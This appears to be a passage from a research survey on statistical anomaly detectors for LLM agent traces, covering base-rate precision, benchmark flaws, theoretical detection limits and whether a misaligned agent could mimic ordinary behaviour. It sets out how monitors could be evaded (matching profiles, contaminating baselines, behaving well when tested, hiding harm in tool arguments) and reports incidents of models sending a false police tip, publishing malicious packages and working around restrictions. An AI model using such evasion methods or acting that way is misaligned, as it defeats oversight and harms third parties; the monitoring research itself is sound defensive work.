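A tool call may set off thousands of system calls inside the tool, but the agent's trace records the model's tool call and none of the system calls that follow. An overseer could also run a traditional system-call detector on the machine to record what the tools did.

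### Hijacked agents, faulty agents and misaligned agents

Praetor and Agent-Sentry were designed to defend against indirect prompt injection and were tested on attacks by outsiders. Liu and colleagues consider a wider range of anomalies, including accidental tool errors, but they trace all of them to either the user's instructions or the tools' responses. Cho and colleagues mostly try to detect poor work, as does TrajAD. None of these studies was designed to test a misaligned agent.

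Some of the checks could apply to a misaligned model anyway. Praetor would block a call outside its profile whether an outsider or the model's own aims had caused it. But Dang assumes that the training traces are harmless and recommends collecting them in a controlled environment. That keeps planted text out of the profile, but a misaligned model's own habits could still enter it.

Agent-Sentry's central idea transfers less well to misaligned agents. Agent-Sentry looks for arguments that came from untrusted sources, because a hijacker has to deliver instructions through one. A misaligned agent doesn't need outside instructions and could take every argument from the user's request or from trusted tools. The detector would also be relying on that agent's own account of where the arguments came from. Sequeira and colleagues assume that the underlying model is trustworthy until outside text corrupts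 it, which is reasonable for the threat they study but rules out a misaligned agent.

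## How reliable are these detectors when attacks are rare?

Researchers mostly tested the detectors in the previous section on data with many attacks, but attacks are probably much rarer in ordinary use. Precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks, falls as attacks become rarer, so a detector that looks accurate in a test can produce mostly false alerts in ordinary use.

### The base-rate problem

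*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) begins with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike. One person in 10,000 has the disease. In a population of a million, the test flags 99 of the 100 sick people but also 9,999 healthy ones. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being sick. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring how rare the disease is.

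Axelsson then imagined a small computer network with 100,000 events a day, two of them attacks. Even if a detector caught both attacks, it would need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, it would raise 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms would be real. Two anomaly detectors from a 1993 study had false-positive rates at least ten times too high for this network. The hidden Markov model that Warrender and colleagues tested came close to the requirement.

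Real use differs from a test in more than the rarity of attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) cites a 2010 paper in which Sommer and Paxson argued that anomaly-based intrusion detection falls outside the "closed world" that most machine learning assumes. In a closed world, the training data cover the kinds of cases that will come up later, but a network or an AI agent keeps producing new kinds.

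### Calculating precision

Let *π* be the share of sessions that contain an attack, *R* the detector's recall and *F* its false-positive rate. Then

precision = *πR* / (*πR* + (1 − *π*)*F*)

The numerator is the share of all sessions that the detector flags correctly, and the denominator is the share that it flags at all. One simple detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested had a recall of 0.771 and a false-positive rate of 0.192. If 2% of sessions contain an attack, its precision is

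(0.02 × 0.771) / (0.02 × 0.771 + 0.98 × 0.192) = 0.0154 / 0.2036 ≈ 0.076

In 1,000 sessions, the detector would catch about 15 of the 20 attacks and wrongly flag about 188 harmless sessions. That is about 12 false alerts for each true one. Applying the same formula to other attack rates gives these results:

| Sessions with an attack | Precision | False alerts per true alert |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 0.25 |
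| 10% | 31% | 2.2 |
| 2% | 7.6% | 12 |
| 1% | 3.9% | 25 |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 249 |

The detector's AUROC is 0.879 in every row, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common attacks are. At a 2% attack rate, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 1.6%, with the same recall, for half of its alerts to be real.

The absence of an alert is also less informative than it seems. At a 2% attack rate, about 99.4% of the sessions that this detector doesn't flag are harmless, but a detector that never raised an alarm would score 98% on the same measure.

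### How rare are attacks on agents?

Abbasi and colleagues expect successful hijacks to be a small but unknown share of an organization's agent sessions. They use attack rates from 1% to 10%, because they had too little data to go lower. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting an agent's harmful actions, uses 8%, based on how often users make malicious requests. Its developers acknowledge that the rate of such requests is only a stand-in for how often a model behaves badly. Even at 8%, no model they evaluated had both acceptable precision and few enough missed attacks for real use.

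Other evidence suggests much lower rates. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found planted instructions on about 11,700 web pages among 1.2 billion addresses, or roughly one in 100,000. The search must have missed some planted instructions, and an agent may read many pages in one session. But an agent that reads a planted instruction won't necessarily follow it.

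There is even less evidence about misaligned agents. In March 2026, OpenAI released figures from five months of monitoring tens of millions of sessions by its own coding agents, SecurityBrief reported. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them during OpenAI's deliberate tests, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. That is at most about one alert in 10,000 sessions. If attacks were that rare, the detector in the table would raise about 2,500 false alerts for each true one. But OpenAI's count includes only what its monitor flagged, so it would leave out a misaligned agent whose behavior looked ordinary.

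### What eleven evaluations left out

Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read agent traces, including those of Praetor, TraceAegis, Agent-Sentry and TrajAD. In test sets with both harmless and abnormal traces, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. None of the evaluations varied that share. Six didn't test their detectors on data from a second benchmark or source, and only Praetor's tested against adaptive attackers. The audit wasn't a systematic review, so it may have missed some work.

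Such test sets inflate both precision and F1. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) concludes that F1 on a benchmark reveals little about how a detector will perform in use.

To measure what such evaluations leave out, Abbasi and colleagues trained several simple detectors on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic agent traces. They set each detector's threshold to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data, then kept it fixed. The simplest detector uses only general features of behavior, such as trace length and the number of different tools. A second detector, the one in the calculation above, also uses counts of how often the agent called each tool. The sequence model is a small neural network that uses the order of the tool names along with the general features. Another detector uses the words that occur in the full text of every step.

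Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta's LlamaFirewall software. It gives a language model the user's request and a record of what the agent has done, without any tool results, and prompts it to judge whether the latest step serves a goal the user never set. They ran it with Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, and with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a commercial model. They used AlignmentCheck's own rule, which flags a trace if the model flags any step in it.

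| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General behavior | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% |
| Behavior and tool counts | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| Full text | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | At least 77% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

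The sequence model did much better than the detectors based on general behavior and tool counts, but about three-quarters of its alerts would be false at a 2% attack rate. Its recall also fell well short of the 80% that the threshold was meant to achieve. The full-text detector's nearly perfect result was misleading, as a test on other data showed.

Precision also depends on which harmless traces are in the test. AgentDrift includes "hard negatives", harmless traces that are difficult to tell apart from attacks. The detector that uses behavior and tool counts flagged 11.8% of the ordinary harmless traces but 38.7% of the hard negatives. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. Precision would be closer to the lower figure in an organization whose agents often do unusual but legitimate work.

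### When an agent gets new tools

Agents' tools change more often than an operating system's system calls. Abbasi and colleagues simulated this by hiding the names of some tools during testing, so the detectors treated them as unknown. When every tool was known, the sequence model had an AUROC of 0.936, the detector with tool counts 0.879, and the detector that uses only general behavior 0.830. When every tool was unknown, the order reversed. The sequence model fell to 0.674 and the detector with tool counts to 0.787, while the general-behavior detector stayed at 0.830 because it never used tool names. When about half the tool calls were to unknown tools, the more elaborate detectors had already lost their advantage over the simpler ones.

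The threshold also failed, with the sequence model's false-positive rate rising from 4.5% to 73.7%. At that rate, it would have flagged more than 700 of every 1,000 harmless sessions. Praetor likewise made many more harmless tasks fail after Dang replaced some of the agent's tools.

Much of this damage occurs because the sequence model represents every unknown tool by the same placeholder, which never appeared in its training data. Abbasi and colleagues trained another version in which the placeholder randomly replaced a fifth of the tool names. When every tool was unknown, this version had an AUROC of 0.794 and a false-positive rate of no more than 7%. It also did slightly better than the original when all the tools were familiar.

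Better training didn't solve every problem with thresholds. Another detector turns the text of each step into a list of numbers, so it has no untrained placeholder. When the researchers tested it on types of work left out of training, it still ranked the traces well and its AUROC stayed high. But its alarm became unusable, because the threshold produced many more false alarms than before in medical, coding and web tasks and missed most of the attacks in banking.

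### When the data come from somewhere else

The hardest test used AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of five commercial models. Abbasi and colleagues used 2,294 traces of hijacked agents and 392 harmless ones. None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift told the two apart better than chance, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.52. The detector with tool counts flagged 22.4% of the harmless traces and 22.5% of the hijacked ones.

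The AgentDojo attacks could be detected. When the researchers trained the same kinds of detector on AgentDojo, AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.996 on new tasks. The full-text detector did best there, as it had on AgentDrift, but its AUROC was only 0.52 when they trained it on one benchmark and tested it on the other.

Both benchmarks contain clues that have little to do with how a hijacked agent behaves. On AgentDrift, "2026" appeared in 74% of the ordinary harmless training traces but in fewer than 5% of the attacked ones, because the different kinds of trace came from different templates. On AgentDojo, a few fixed phrases from the planted instructions appeared in nearly every hijacked trace and in no harmless one. A detector can score very well by learning such clues, which may be absent from a real organization's data. Abbasi and colleagues also found that a cue outsiders can influence could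 reduce the sequence model's recall on AgentDrift to zero.

AlignmentCheck did much better on AgentDojo, with an AUROC of 0.93 for both language models. It wasn't trained on either benchmark, and its question about the user's goal may be closer to what makes an action a hijacking. But Meta had evaluated AlignmentCheck's prompt on AgentDojo, so this result may be somewhat inflated.

Rare attacks were still a problem. With Llama, AlignmentCheck flagged 90.0% of the hijacked traces and 17.3% of the harmless ones, which gives a precision of 9.6% at a 2% attack rate. With Claude, it flagged 88.3% of the hijacked traces and 3.8% of the harmless ones, which raises precision to 32%. Because there were so few harmless traces, the precision with Claude could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 59%. Using the better model clearly helped on this benchmark but not on AgentDrift, where Claude flagged more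 harmless traces than Llama did.

The tests by Abbasi and colleagues also have limits. AgentDrift is synthetic, and the researchers compared only one pair of benchmarks and tested their own simple detectors instead of published systems such as Praetor. Their results show that a high score on a single benchmark is weak evidence that a detector would work elsewhere, but they don't show that Praetor would fail on new data.

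### New tasks and changed arguments

The way researchers split their data can also inflate a detector's score. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak used a benchmark in which agents repeatedly performed the same 80 tasks. With a random split, traces of the same task can appear in both the training and test data. A detector can then score well by learning which tools belong to each task, without learning much about attacks.

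Zavrak first gave the detector the order of the calls but only metadata about their content: the tool names, the lengths of the responses and a number computed from each call's arguments. Its AUROC was 0.898 with a random split but only 0.640 when all the test tasks were new. When the detector had the text of the arguments and responses instead of the metadata, the figures were 0.992 and 0.891. The best detector in the study also used this text but ignored the order of the calls, and its AUROC on new tasks was 0.975.

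Abbasi and colleagues, by contrast, found that new tasks made little difference. This is probably because a new AgentDrift task has the same set of tools as other tasks of its type.

Zavrak's attacks mostly changed the content of arguments and responses, which explains why tool names and order helped so little. The attacks that changed only arguments were the hardest to detect. A detector with access to the text caught 87% of the attacks that changed both arguments and responses but only 37% of those that changed arguments alone, though the second figure comes from just 57 attacks. Like mimicry attacks, these attacks left most of the trace ordinary, although they weren't designed to evade the detector.

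If only 2% of cases were attacks, most alerts from even the best detector in that study would be false alarms. Its recall of 92.7% and false-positive rate of 7.1% imply a precision of about 21% at that attack rate.

### Why false alarms help a mimic

False alarms waste an overseer's time and can also make the overseer distrust real alarms. Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms computer security staff would tolerate, but studies of power stations and factories suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half its warnings are false. Axelsson also repeats old security lore that a burglar should try to get past an alarm while the building is in normal use, because staff are then more used to false alarms and less likely to react if it goes off.

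If a team can't keep up with the alerts, it can raise the alert threshold, but the detector will then miss more attacks. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports this tradeoff for a detector of failed agent runs. The detector's precision was 98% in a test where 87% of the runs failed. At a more realistic failure rate of 5%, precision would be only 25%. Lowering the false-positive rate from 10% to 5% would raise precision to 38%, but recall would fall from 63% to 58%. The paper recommends choosing the threshold according to how many alerts a team can handle.

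The loss can be much larger with unfamiliar tools. Abbasi and colleagues tried to correct their thresholds by using 200 unlabeled traces from the new type of work to bring the number of alerts back to its earlier level. At a 2% attack rate, the sequence model's recall fell to between 12% and 27%, so it would have missed most of the attacks even though the number of alerts was manageable.

Mimicry is easier when a team can review only a few sessions. Suppose it can review 20 of every 1,000 and picks the 20 with the most suspicious scores. An attack escapes review if at least 20 other sessions score as more suspicious, so it doesn't need to look typical. Harmless sessions can easily fill those 20 places if the agents do varied work or have recently received new tools.

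Some detectors can't reduce their alerts gradually. AlignmentCheck's own rule outputs only yes or no, and other monitors give many traces the same top score. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* points out that if 5% of harmless traces get the highest possible score, no threshold can bring the false-positive rate below 5% without turning the alarm off.

Checking every tool call also creates many chances for a false alarm in a long session. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) describes a detector for calls that leak information, with a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless calls. The detector flagged at least one call in 59% of the sessions, and only 24% of the flagged calls were real leaks. Stopping the agent at the first flag would stop most sessions, so the threshold for stopping a session has to account for all of its calls together.

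Low precision matters less if a language model reviews the alerts before a person does. On AgentDrift, the sequence model would flag only about 58 of every 1,000 sessions at a 2% attack rate, so a second check would take little compute. If AlignmentCheck with Llama reviewed those sessions and its mistakes were independent of the sequence model's, precision would rise from 24% to about 54%, while recall would fall from 68% to about 58%. The gain in precision would probably be smaller in practice, because both models would wrongly flag some of the same harmless sessions. The second check also could not catch attacks that the sequence model had missed.

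## What can no statistical detector do?

Better training data or a better threshold might fix many of the failures in the previous section, but even a perfectly designed detector would be limited to the information in the log. If harmful and harmless sessions leave the same records equally often, no detector can use those records to tell the sessions apart.

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) describes an older version of this result, which Cachin proved for steganography, the practice of hiding messages inside innocent-looking ones. If messages with hidden content have exactly the same probability distribution as ordinary messages, no statistical test can tell them apart. Usually the two distributions differ a little, and the size of the difference limits how well any detector can do.

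### The gap between recall and false alarms

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Suppose every session of an agent leaves one of four kinds of trace. (The percentages are invented.)

| Kind of trace | Harmless sessions | Harmful sessions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% |
| B | 30% | 30% |
| C | 15% | 15% |
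| D | 5% | 15% |

A detector that flags only D has a recall of 15% and a false-positive rate of 5%, a gap of 10 percentage points. If it flags C as well, both rates rise by 15 points and the gap stays the same. No other choice widens it, so the total variation distance is 0.10. For any detector,

recall − false-positive rate ≤ total variation distance

*Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) applies this bound to monitors of AI agents. The distance is between the distributions of what the monitor records, so two monitors that record different things about the same agent can have different limits.

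In an example from Garland (2026), *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, the distance between a student's writing and AI-generated text is 0.05, so a detector that wrongly flags 1% of the student's essays can catch at most 6% of the AI-generated ones. At the same rates, an overseer checking 1,000 agent sessions, 20 of them attacks, would catch about one attack and get about ten false alarms.

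A detector's failure doesn't prove that the distance is small, as Garland points out, because the detector may simply be a poor one. On AgentDojo, for example, some of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained did no better than chance, while another reached an AUROC of 0.996. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, give a formula for the highest AUROC possible at a given distance *d*:

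AUROC ≤ ½ + *d* − *d*²/2

An AUROC of 0.996 therefore requires a distance of at least 0.91, far from the zero that the failed detectors might have suggested.

### How small differences add up

Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how much evidence an observation provides, on average. If *P* is the distribution of harmful behavior and *Q* the distribution of harmless behavior, it is

*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) ln(*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*))

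The divergence is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. It is the extra cross-entropy per step that comes from scoring harmful behavior with a profile of harmless behavior.

A divergence of 0.0001 nats per step is tiny. If a harmless agent chooses between two steps equally often, a harmful agent would have that divergence if it chose the first one 50.7% of the time. But divergence adds up over a trace, to 0.01 nats after 100 steps and 1 nat after 10,000. Pinsker's inequality, one of the standard tools listed in *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024), turns the total into a limit on the total variation distance:

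total variation distance ≤ √(*D*/2)

The last column below gives the gap the best possible detector would achieve in the 50.7% example if every choice were independent of the others.

| Steps | Total divergence | Ceiling on the gap | Actual best gap in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 nats | 7 points | 6 points |
| 1,000 | 0.1 nats | 22 points | 18 points |
| 10,000 | 1 nat | 71 points | 52 points |
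| 20,000 | 2 nats | 93 points | 68 points |

At 2 nats, Pinsker's inequality allows a gap of 100 points, the largest possible, so it sets no useful limit. The last ceiling therefore comes from the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, whose bound, √(1 − e^−*D*), is still below 100 points.

A real detector may fall far short of these ceilings. The best possible detector compares how probable a trace is under each distribution, so it needs to know both. An overseer rarely has a representative sample of harmful traces, and can only estimate the harmless distribution from past sessions. To notice a shift from 50% to 50.7%, the overseer must know that the normal figure is 50% and that it hasn't changed. A new customer or a new tool could easily shift the normal figure by more than 0.7 percentage points.

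There may also be no single distribution of normal behavior. Garland gives the example of universities, where every student writes differently and the examiner doesn't know any one student's style. If the university insists on a low false-positive rate for each student, the student whose writing is closest to AI text limits recall, the share of AI text the detector catches. Similarly, if an overseer promises every team in a company few false alarms, the team whose ordinary work looks most like an attack limits the share of attacks the detector can catch.

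As transmissions accumulate, a sender who wants to avoid detection must also hide less information in each one, on average. *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels* (2024) describes a "square-root law", under which the total amount a sender can reliably hide grows only with the square root of the number of transmissions.

### Pooling sessions and copies

Few agent sessions are long enough for a detector to find such small differences. The SWE-agent traces averaged 87 steps, so it would take about 115 of them to reach 10,000 steps. An overseer who judges each session separately will rarely have that much evidence.

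Chakraborty and colleagues made a similar argument in reply to claims that AI-generated text would become impossible to detect. At a distance of 0.1, the best detector has an AUROC of about 0.6 on a single social media post. But an account usually has many posts, and adding posts never reduces the distance. If the posts are independent and the distance for a single post is *d*, Chakraborty and colleagues estimate that detection needs around 1/*d*² posts, or about 100 at a distance of 0.1 and 10,000 at 0.01.

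Pooling records across all copies of a misaligned model makes sense because a slight tendency in one copy would probably appear in the others. Pooling is less suited to detecting hijacking, which may affect only a few sessions. If 2% of sessions are harmful, the distance between a randomly chosen session and a normal one is at most 0.02. An alarm about the whole pool also doesn't identify the sessions responsible.

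Researchers have grouped records in several ways. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) collects evidence by user, since a user's conversations may look harmless one at a time. *Hodoscope* (2026) compares groups of agent runs, such as one model's runs on different benchmarks, and directs a reviewer to behavior that is unusually common in one group. This revealed that agents could recover the correct answers to a coding benchmark from its version history, which had inflated the scores of five models. In three tests, reviewers using *Hodoscope* needed 6 to 23 times less effort to find a confirmed problem than if they had sampled actions at random.

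More records help only if the detector can use them. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested a language model on 26 attacks spread over several sessions. The model caught 14 when it judged each session separately and 13 when it read the full log of all sessions at once. The full log contained strictly more information, so the theoretical limit on detection was at least as high, but the model apparently missed the relevant parts. It caught 19 when a filter first picked out the most suspicious fragments. With so few attacks, only the filter's advantage is large enough to be interesting, and it needs a larger test.

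Pooling sessions also can't help if the normal profile came from the same misaligned model behaving the same way, because the distance between the profile and the model's behavior is then zero, however many sessions are pooled.

### Why matching part of a record isn't enough

Harmful behavior can evade every possible statistical test only if its records have the same distribution as the records of harmless behavior. Matching only the average is much easier, but it isn't enough. Suppose half of an agent's harmless sessions send no emails and half send two. An agent that sends exactly one email in every session has the same average, but a detector that counts emails per session can identify it from the first session.

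An attacker can also be caught when each session looks typical, because the sessions may be unusual as a group. If half of all harmless sessions produce a certain trace, one more session with that trace is unremarkable, but ten in a row would happen by chance only about once in 1,000 times.

The same is true of short windows. In the earlier example, half of the normal traces were "a b c d" and half were "x b c y". Suppose half of a harmful agent's traces are "a b c y" and half are "x b c d". Each of the windows "a b c", "x b c", "b c d" and "b c y" then occurs in half of each agent's traces. The distance is therefore zero for a detector that judges windows of three separately, even if it counts how often each window occurs. For a detector that reads all four calls together, the distance is one, because the two agents never produce the same trace.

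*Symmetric Bounded Indistinguishability* (Williamson, 2026) mentions a version of this that works for strings of any length. One group contains random strings of zeros and ones with an even number of ones, and the other contains those with an odd number. Someone who sees every digit can always tell which group a string belongs to, but someone who sees all but one learns nothing about it, because the missing digit could make the number of ones even or odd.

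A moderately longer window may therefore add very little. Williamson proves this for distributions over long binary strings in which a string's probability depends only on how many ones it contains. For example, if two such distributions match exactly on any 30% of the digits, they are almost identical on any 60%. The theorem doesn't apply directly to agent traces, because the order of an agent's actions matters, but it is a reason not to assume that doubling the window will expose a mimic.

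### Recording more

An overseer can also record more information about each step. This cannot reduce the total variation distance, because a detector can ignore the added information. It may increase the distance a lot if a mimic has matched only what was recorded before, such as the names of the tools but not their arguments.

Cao and colleagues measured how recording more affects the detection of ordinary failures. They had AI agents write programs for tasks such as playing arcade games, along with checks that should raise an alarm if a program stopped working. One program for Seaquest, a game in which a submarine rescues divers, checked that the number of divers on board rose by one whenever the submarine reached a diver. In an altered version of the game, the divers swam away. The submarine never reached one, so the check had nothing to evaluate, and the number of rescues fell to zero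 without an alarm.

The programs' own checks missed 52% of such failures in Seaquest, 48% in another game and 65% in a task about managing a computer service. Cao and colleagues then added 32 statistics about the recorded variables, drawn at random and without regard to what had gone wrong. The miss rates fell to 4%, 15% and 4%, which shows that the records already contained evidence the original checks hadn't used.

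Nobody had disguised these failures, and an adversary who knew about the extra statistics could try to match them too. Broad coverage can also make a monitor useless by causing too many false alarms. When Cao and colleagues had agents write Seaquest monitors that recorded every kind of object and the range of every number, the monitors missed no failures but raised an alarm in 99.8% of normal runs.

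### When the test ends

A detector can't use evidence from a period that nobody recorded, which is a problem for tests run before an agent goes into use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers a model that misbehaves only in circumstances that are rare during testing. If those circumstances come up in one test in 100,000, an evaluator who runs 1,000 tests has about a 1% chance of encountering them. If none of the tests includes them, the transcripts look statistically identical to those of a safe model.

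*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that a test that ends gives no assurance about later behavior if an adversary still has access to the system. The proof assumes that the test records have exactly the same distribution as those of an untouched system, not just the same average rate of violations.

A stricter test doesn't remove this limit. Singh calculates that reliably distinguishing a 45% failure rate from a 46% one would take about 22,942 trials on average, because each trial provides only about 0.0002 nats of evidence. Even then, the result would describe only the period of the test.

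Singh took 48 records of tests that a simulated banking agent had passed and continued each with four more tasks, once with an adversary interfering and once without. The adversary was an outside program, so the experiment did not test a misaligned model. The agent committed security violations in 96 of 192 tasks with interference and in none of the 191 completed tasks without it. Both continuations in each pair started from the same test record, so no one could have predicted from that record which one would go wrong.

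Singh then tested monitors that keep watching after the test and can shut the agent down permanently. The simpler monitor compares a normal violation rate of 5% with a suspected rate of 50%. Its score starts at 1. A violation is ten times as likely at the suspected rate, so it multiplies the score by 10, while a task without a violation multiplies it by about 0.53. The monitor stops the agent when the score reaches 20. If the true rate is never above 5%, the chance that the monitor ever stops the agent is at most one in 20. The other monitor averages the scores for 24 different suspected rates, so it depends less on guessing the true rate well.

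Each run had up to 24 tasks, and the adversary knew the monitor's rule and its current score.

| Monitor | Runs stopped | Average tasks run | Average violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 48 | 24.00 | 12.00 |
| One suspected rate | 38 of 48 | 16.69 | 4.71 |
| 24 suspected rates | 45 of 48 | 12.21 | 3.81 |

Neither monitor raised a false alarm in 48 runs without interference. The better monitor cut violations by 68%, partly because the agent did only about half as much work. Without monitoring, the agent committed one violation every two tasks. At that rate, the tasks that never ran would have produced about 5.9 of the 8.2 violations avoided per run. The other 2.3 were avoided because the violation rate in the tasks that did run fell from 50% to 31%.

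These monitors count confirmed violations, which are much stronger evidence than an unusual sequence of tool calls. In the benchmark, software checks the final state of the simulated bank after every task. An overseer without such a check would have no reliable count to give the monitor. And if the first violation is an irreversible payment, shutting the agent down afterwards won't recover the money.

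## Could a capable misaligned agent keep its actions statistically ordinary?

A misaligned agent could probably do some kinds of harm through an ordinary sequence of actions, especially if the harm lies in what it writes rather than which tools it uses. Harm that takes many unusual steps is much harder to fit into a normal profile. Both are inferences, because no published test has measured this directly. The adversary in Singh's experiment was an outside program, and some parts of a mimicry attack become easier and others harder when the adversary is the agent's own model. In the best-documented cases of real misbehavior, which date from 2026, models pursued their tasks recklessly but made no known attempt to look normal to their overseers.

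### How a misaligned agent differs from the attacker of 2002

Wagner and Soto's assumptions about an attacker only partly fit a misaligned agent.

| | Attacker of 2002 | Misaligned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining control | Has to break in, which may cause mismatches | Has control from the start |
| Source of the profile | The program's runs before the attack | Often the same model's earlier runs |
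| Knowledge of the profile | Can train a copy of the detector | Usually sees only its own session |
| Choice of actions | Writes out an exact list of calls | Generates each step with some randomness |
| Room for harm | Whatever the detector and the program's privileges allow | Whatever the detector and the agent's tools allow |
| Records left behind | Those of one takeover | Possibly similar ones from many copies |

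The lack of a break-in helps the agent, since the break-in caused many of the mismatches in some of the older attacks.

It is harder to assess how much an agent would know about the detector's profile. An agent normally has no access to the logs of other sessions, the counts that the detector learned from them or the alert threshold. But it needs this knowledge less than an outside attacker does. An outsider has to imitate a program, whereas most of a misaligned agent's work may be the same ordinary work that went into the profile, so only the harmful part would have to be made to fit in.

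### When the profile already contains the misbehavior

Detectors for agents usually learn from recorded runs, and a misaligned model may have produced those runs. In the earlier example of an agent that files expense claims, submitting a claim straight after reading a receipt had a surprise of six bits because it had never happened in training. If the agent had already done this with 6 of the 60 receipts in the training data, the surprise would be only 3.2 bits. With 30 of them, it would be about one bit, no more than for the agent's ordinary decision about whether any receipts remain.

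An overseer could try to prevent this by reading the training traces or by learning the profile from a more trusted model. Using a more trusted model gives a cleaner baseline, but the profile may not distinguish that model from the monitored one. The harness and the tasks produce much of the pattern in a trace, so models with different aims could produce similar sequences.

A model might also behave well while the overseer collects the profile and misbehave later, which would give the detector a real change to find. There is some evidence that models behave differently when they suspect a test, though it is hard to interpret. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The researchers put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises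 and measured how often each model attacked people who had nothing to do with the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, tried to deliver malicious code to such people in 60% of its runs. In only 2% of runs, it mentioned in its reasoning that the exercise might be a test of alignment. Anthropic's newer models attacked in 1% of runs or fewer, but they also suspected a test much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

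A model can recognize a test without knowing the detector's normal profile. If it does, a profile built from test traces may describe only how the model behaves during tests. Later misbehavior might stand out against that profile, but so would every harmless difference between testing and real use, which would add to the false alarms.

### Harm inside an ordinary sequence

A case from July 2026 shows how little a harmful trace may differ from a harmless one. Anthropic had assigned its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a police tip form, which the model used to submit an invented witness account.

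According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the website gave no description of the perpetrator.

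Opening a page, filling in a form and submitting it is probably a normal sequence for an agent with this job. The harm was in the submitted text, which is an argument of the tool call. A detector like Praetor, which compares text with the training examples, might have done better than a sequence-based one, but the agent's tasks changed with every page, so its ordinary text must have varied widely. Nobody has published a test of either kind of detector on this trace. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the model chose a form to avoid notice.

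Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) recounts that the model submitted the tip on July 18 and that Anthropic found it in its own test logs on September 28, 72 days later. The Philadelphia police, whose system had marked the tip as spam, called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The delay shows that a harmful trace can sit unread in a log for months. It isn't evidence that an anomaly detector failed, because Anthropic doesn't report having run one on the trace.

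Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes three other kinds of behavior: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, working around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to get around a tool's limits. Anthropic judged that every case it had found had minimal real-world impact.

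### Harm that needs unusual actions

Some harmful goals can't be reached through a few routine steps. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The exercises were supposed to be simulations, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The session ran to nearly 1,900 actions, and the model spent most of it trying to get past obstacles to publishing. It tried to register email accounts, searched for a phone number and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one. Anthropic comments that such an exercise is unlikely to involve searching for cryptocurrency. A profile of ordinary exercises would probably contain few sequences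 like these.

Whether a detector would notice a misaligned agent's actions depends on what the detector records. One that gives every command the same label, as in the SWE-smith data, could miss them.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes another incident, in which an anomaly did expose the agents' behavior. On July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a test, and the investigation found that agents had been acting against real people and organizations. The anomaly was in the network traffic, so it doesn't directly support detectors that analyze the order of tool calls, but it shows that an agent's actions can leave evidence in records other than its own trace.

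### Can models control their own statistics?

A detector that counts frequencies makes mimicry harder, because the agent has to take different actions in the same proportions as in harmless sessions. Several studies suggest that language models are bad at this.

Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested 11 models on 15 probability distributions, from coin flips to complicated curves. They requested 1,000 numbers both in one response and in 1,000 separate calls, and used a statistical test to compare the numbers with the requested distribution. When models produced all the numbers in one response, the median model passed for only 7% of the distributions, and the best passed for 40%. With separate calls, ten models failed for every distribution, and the other passed for one.

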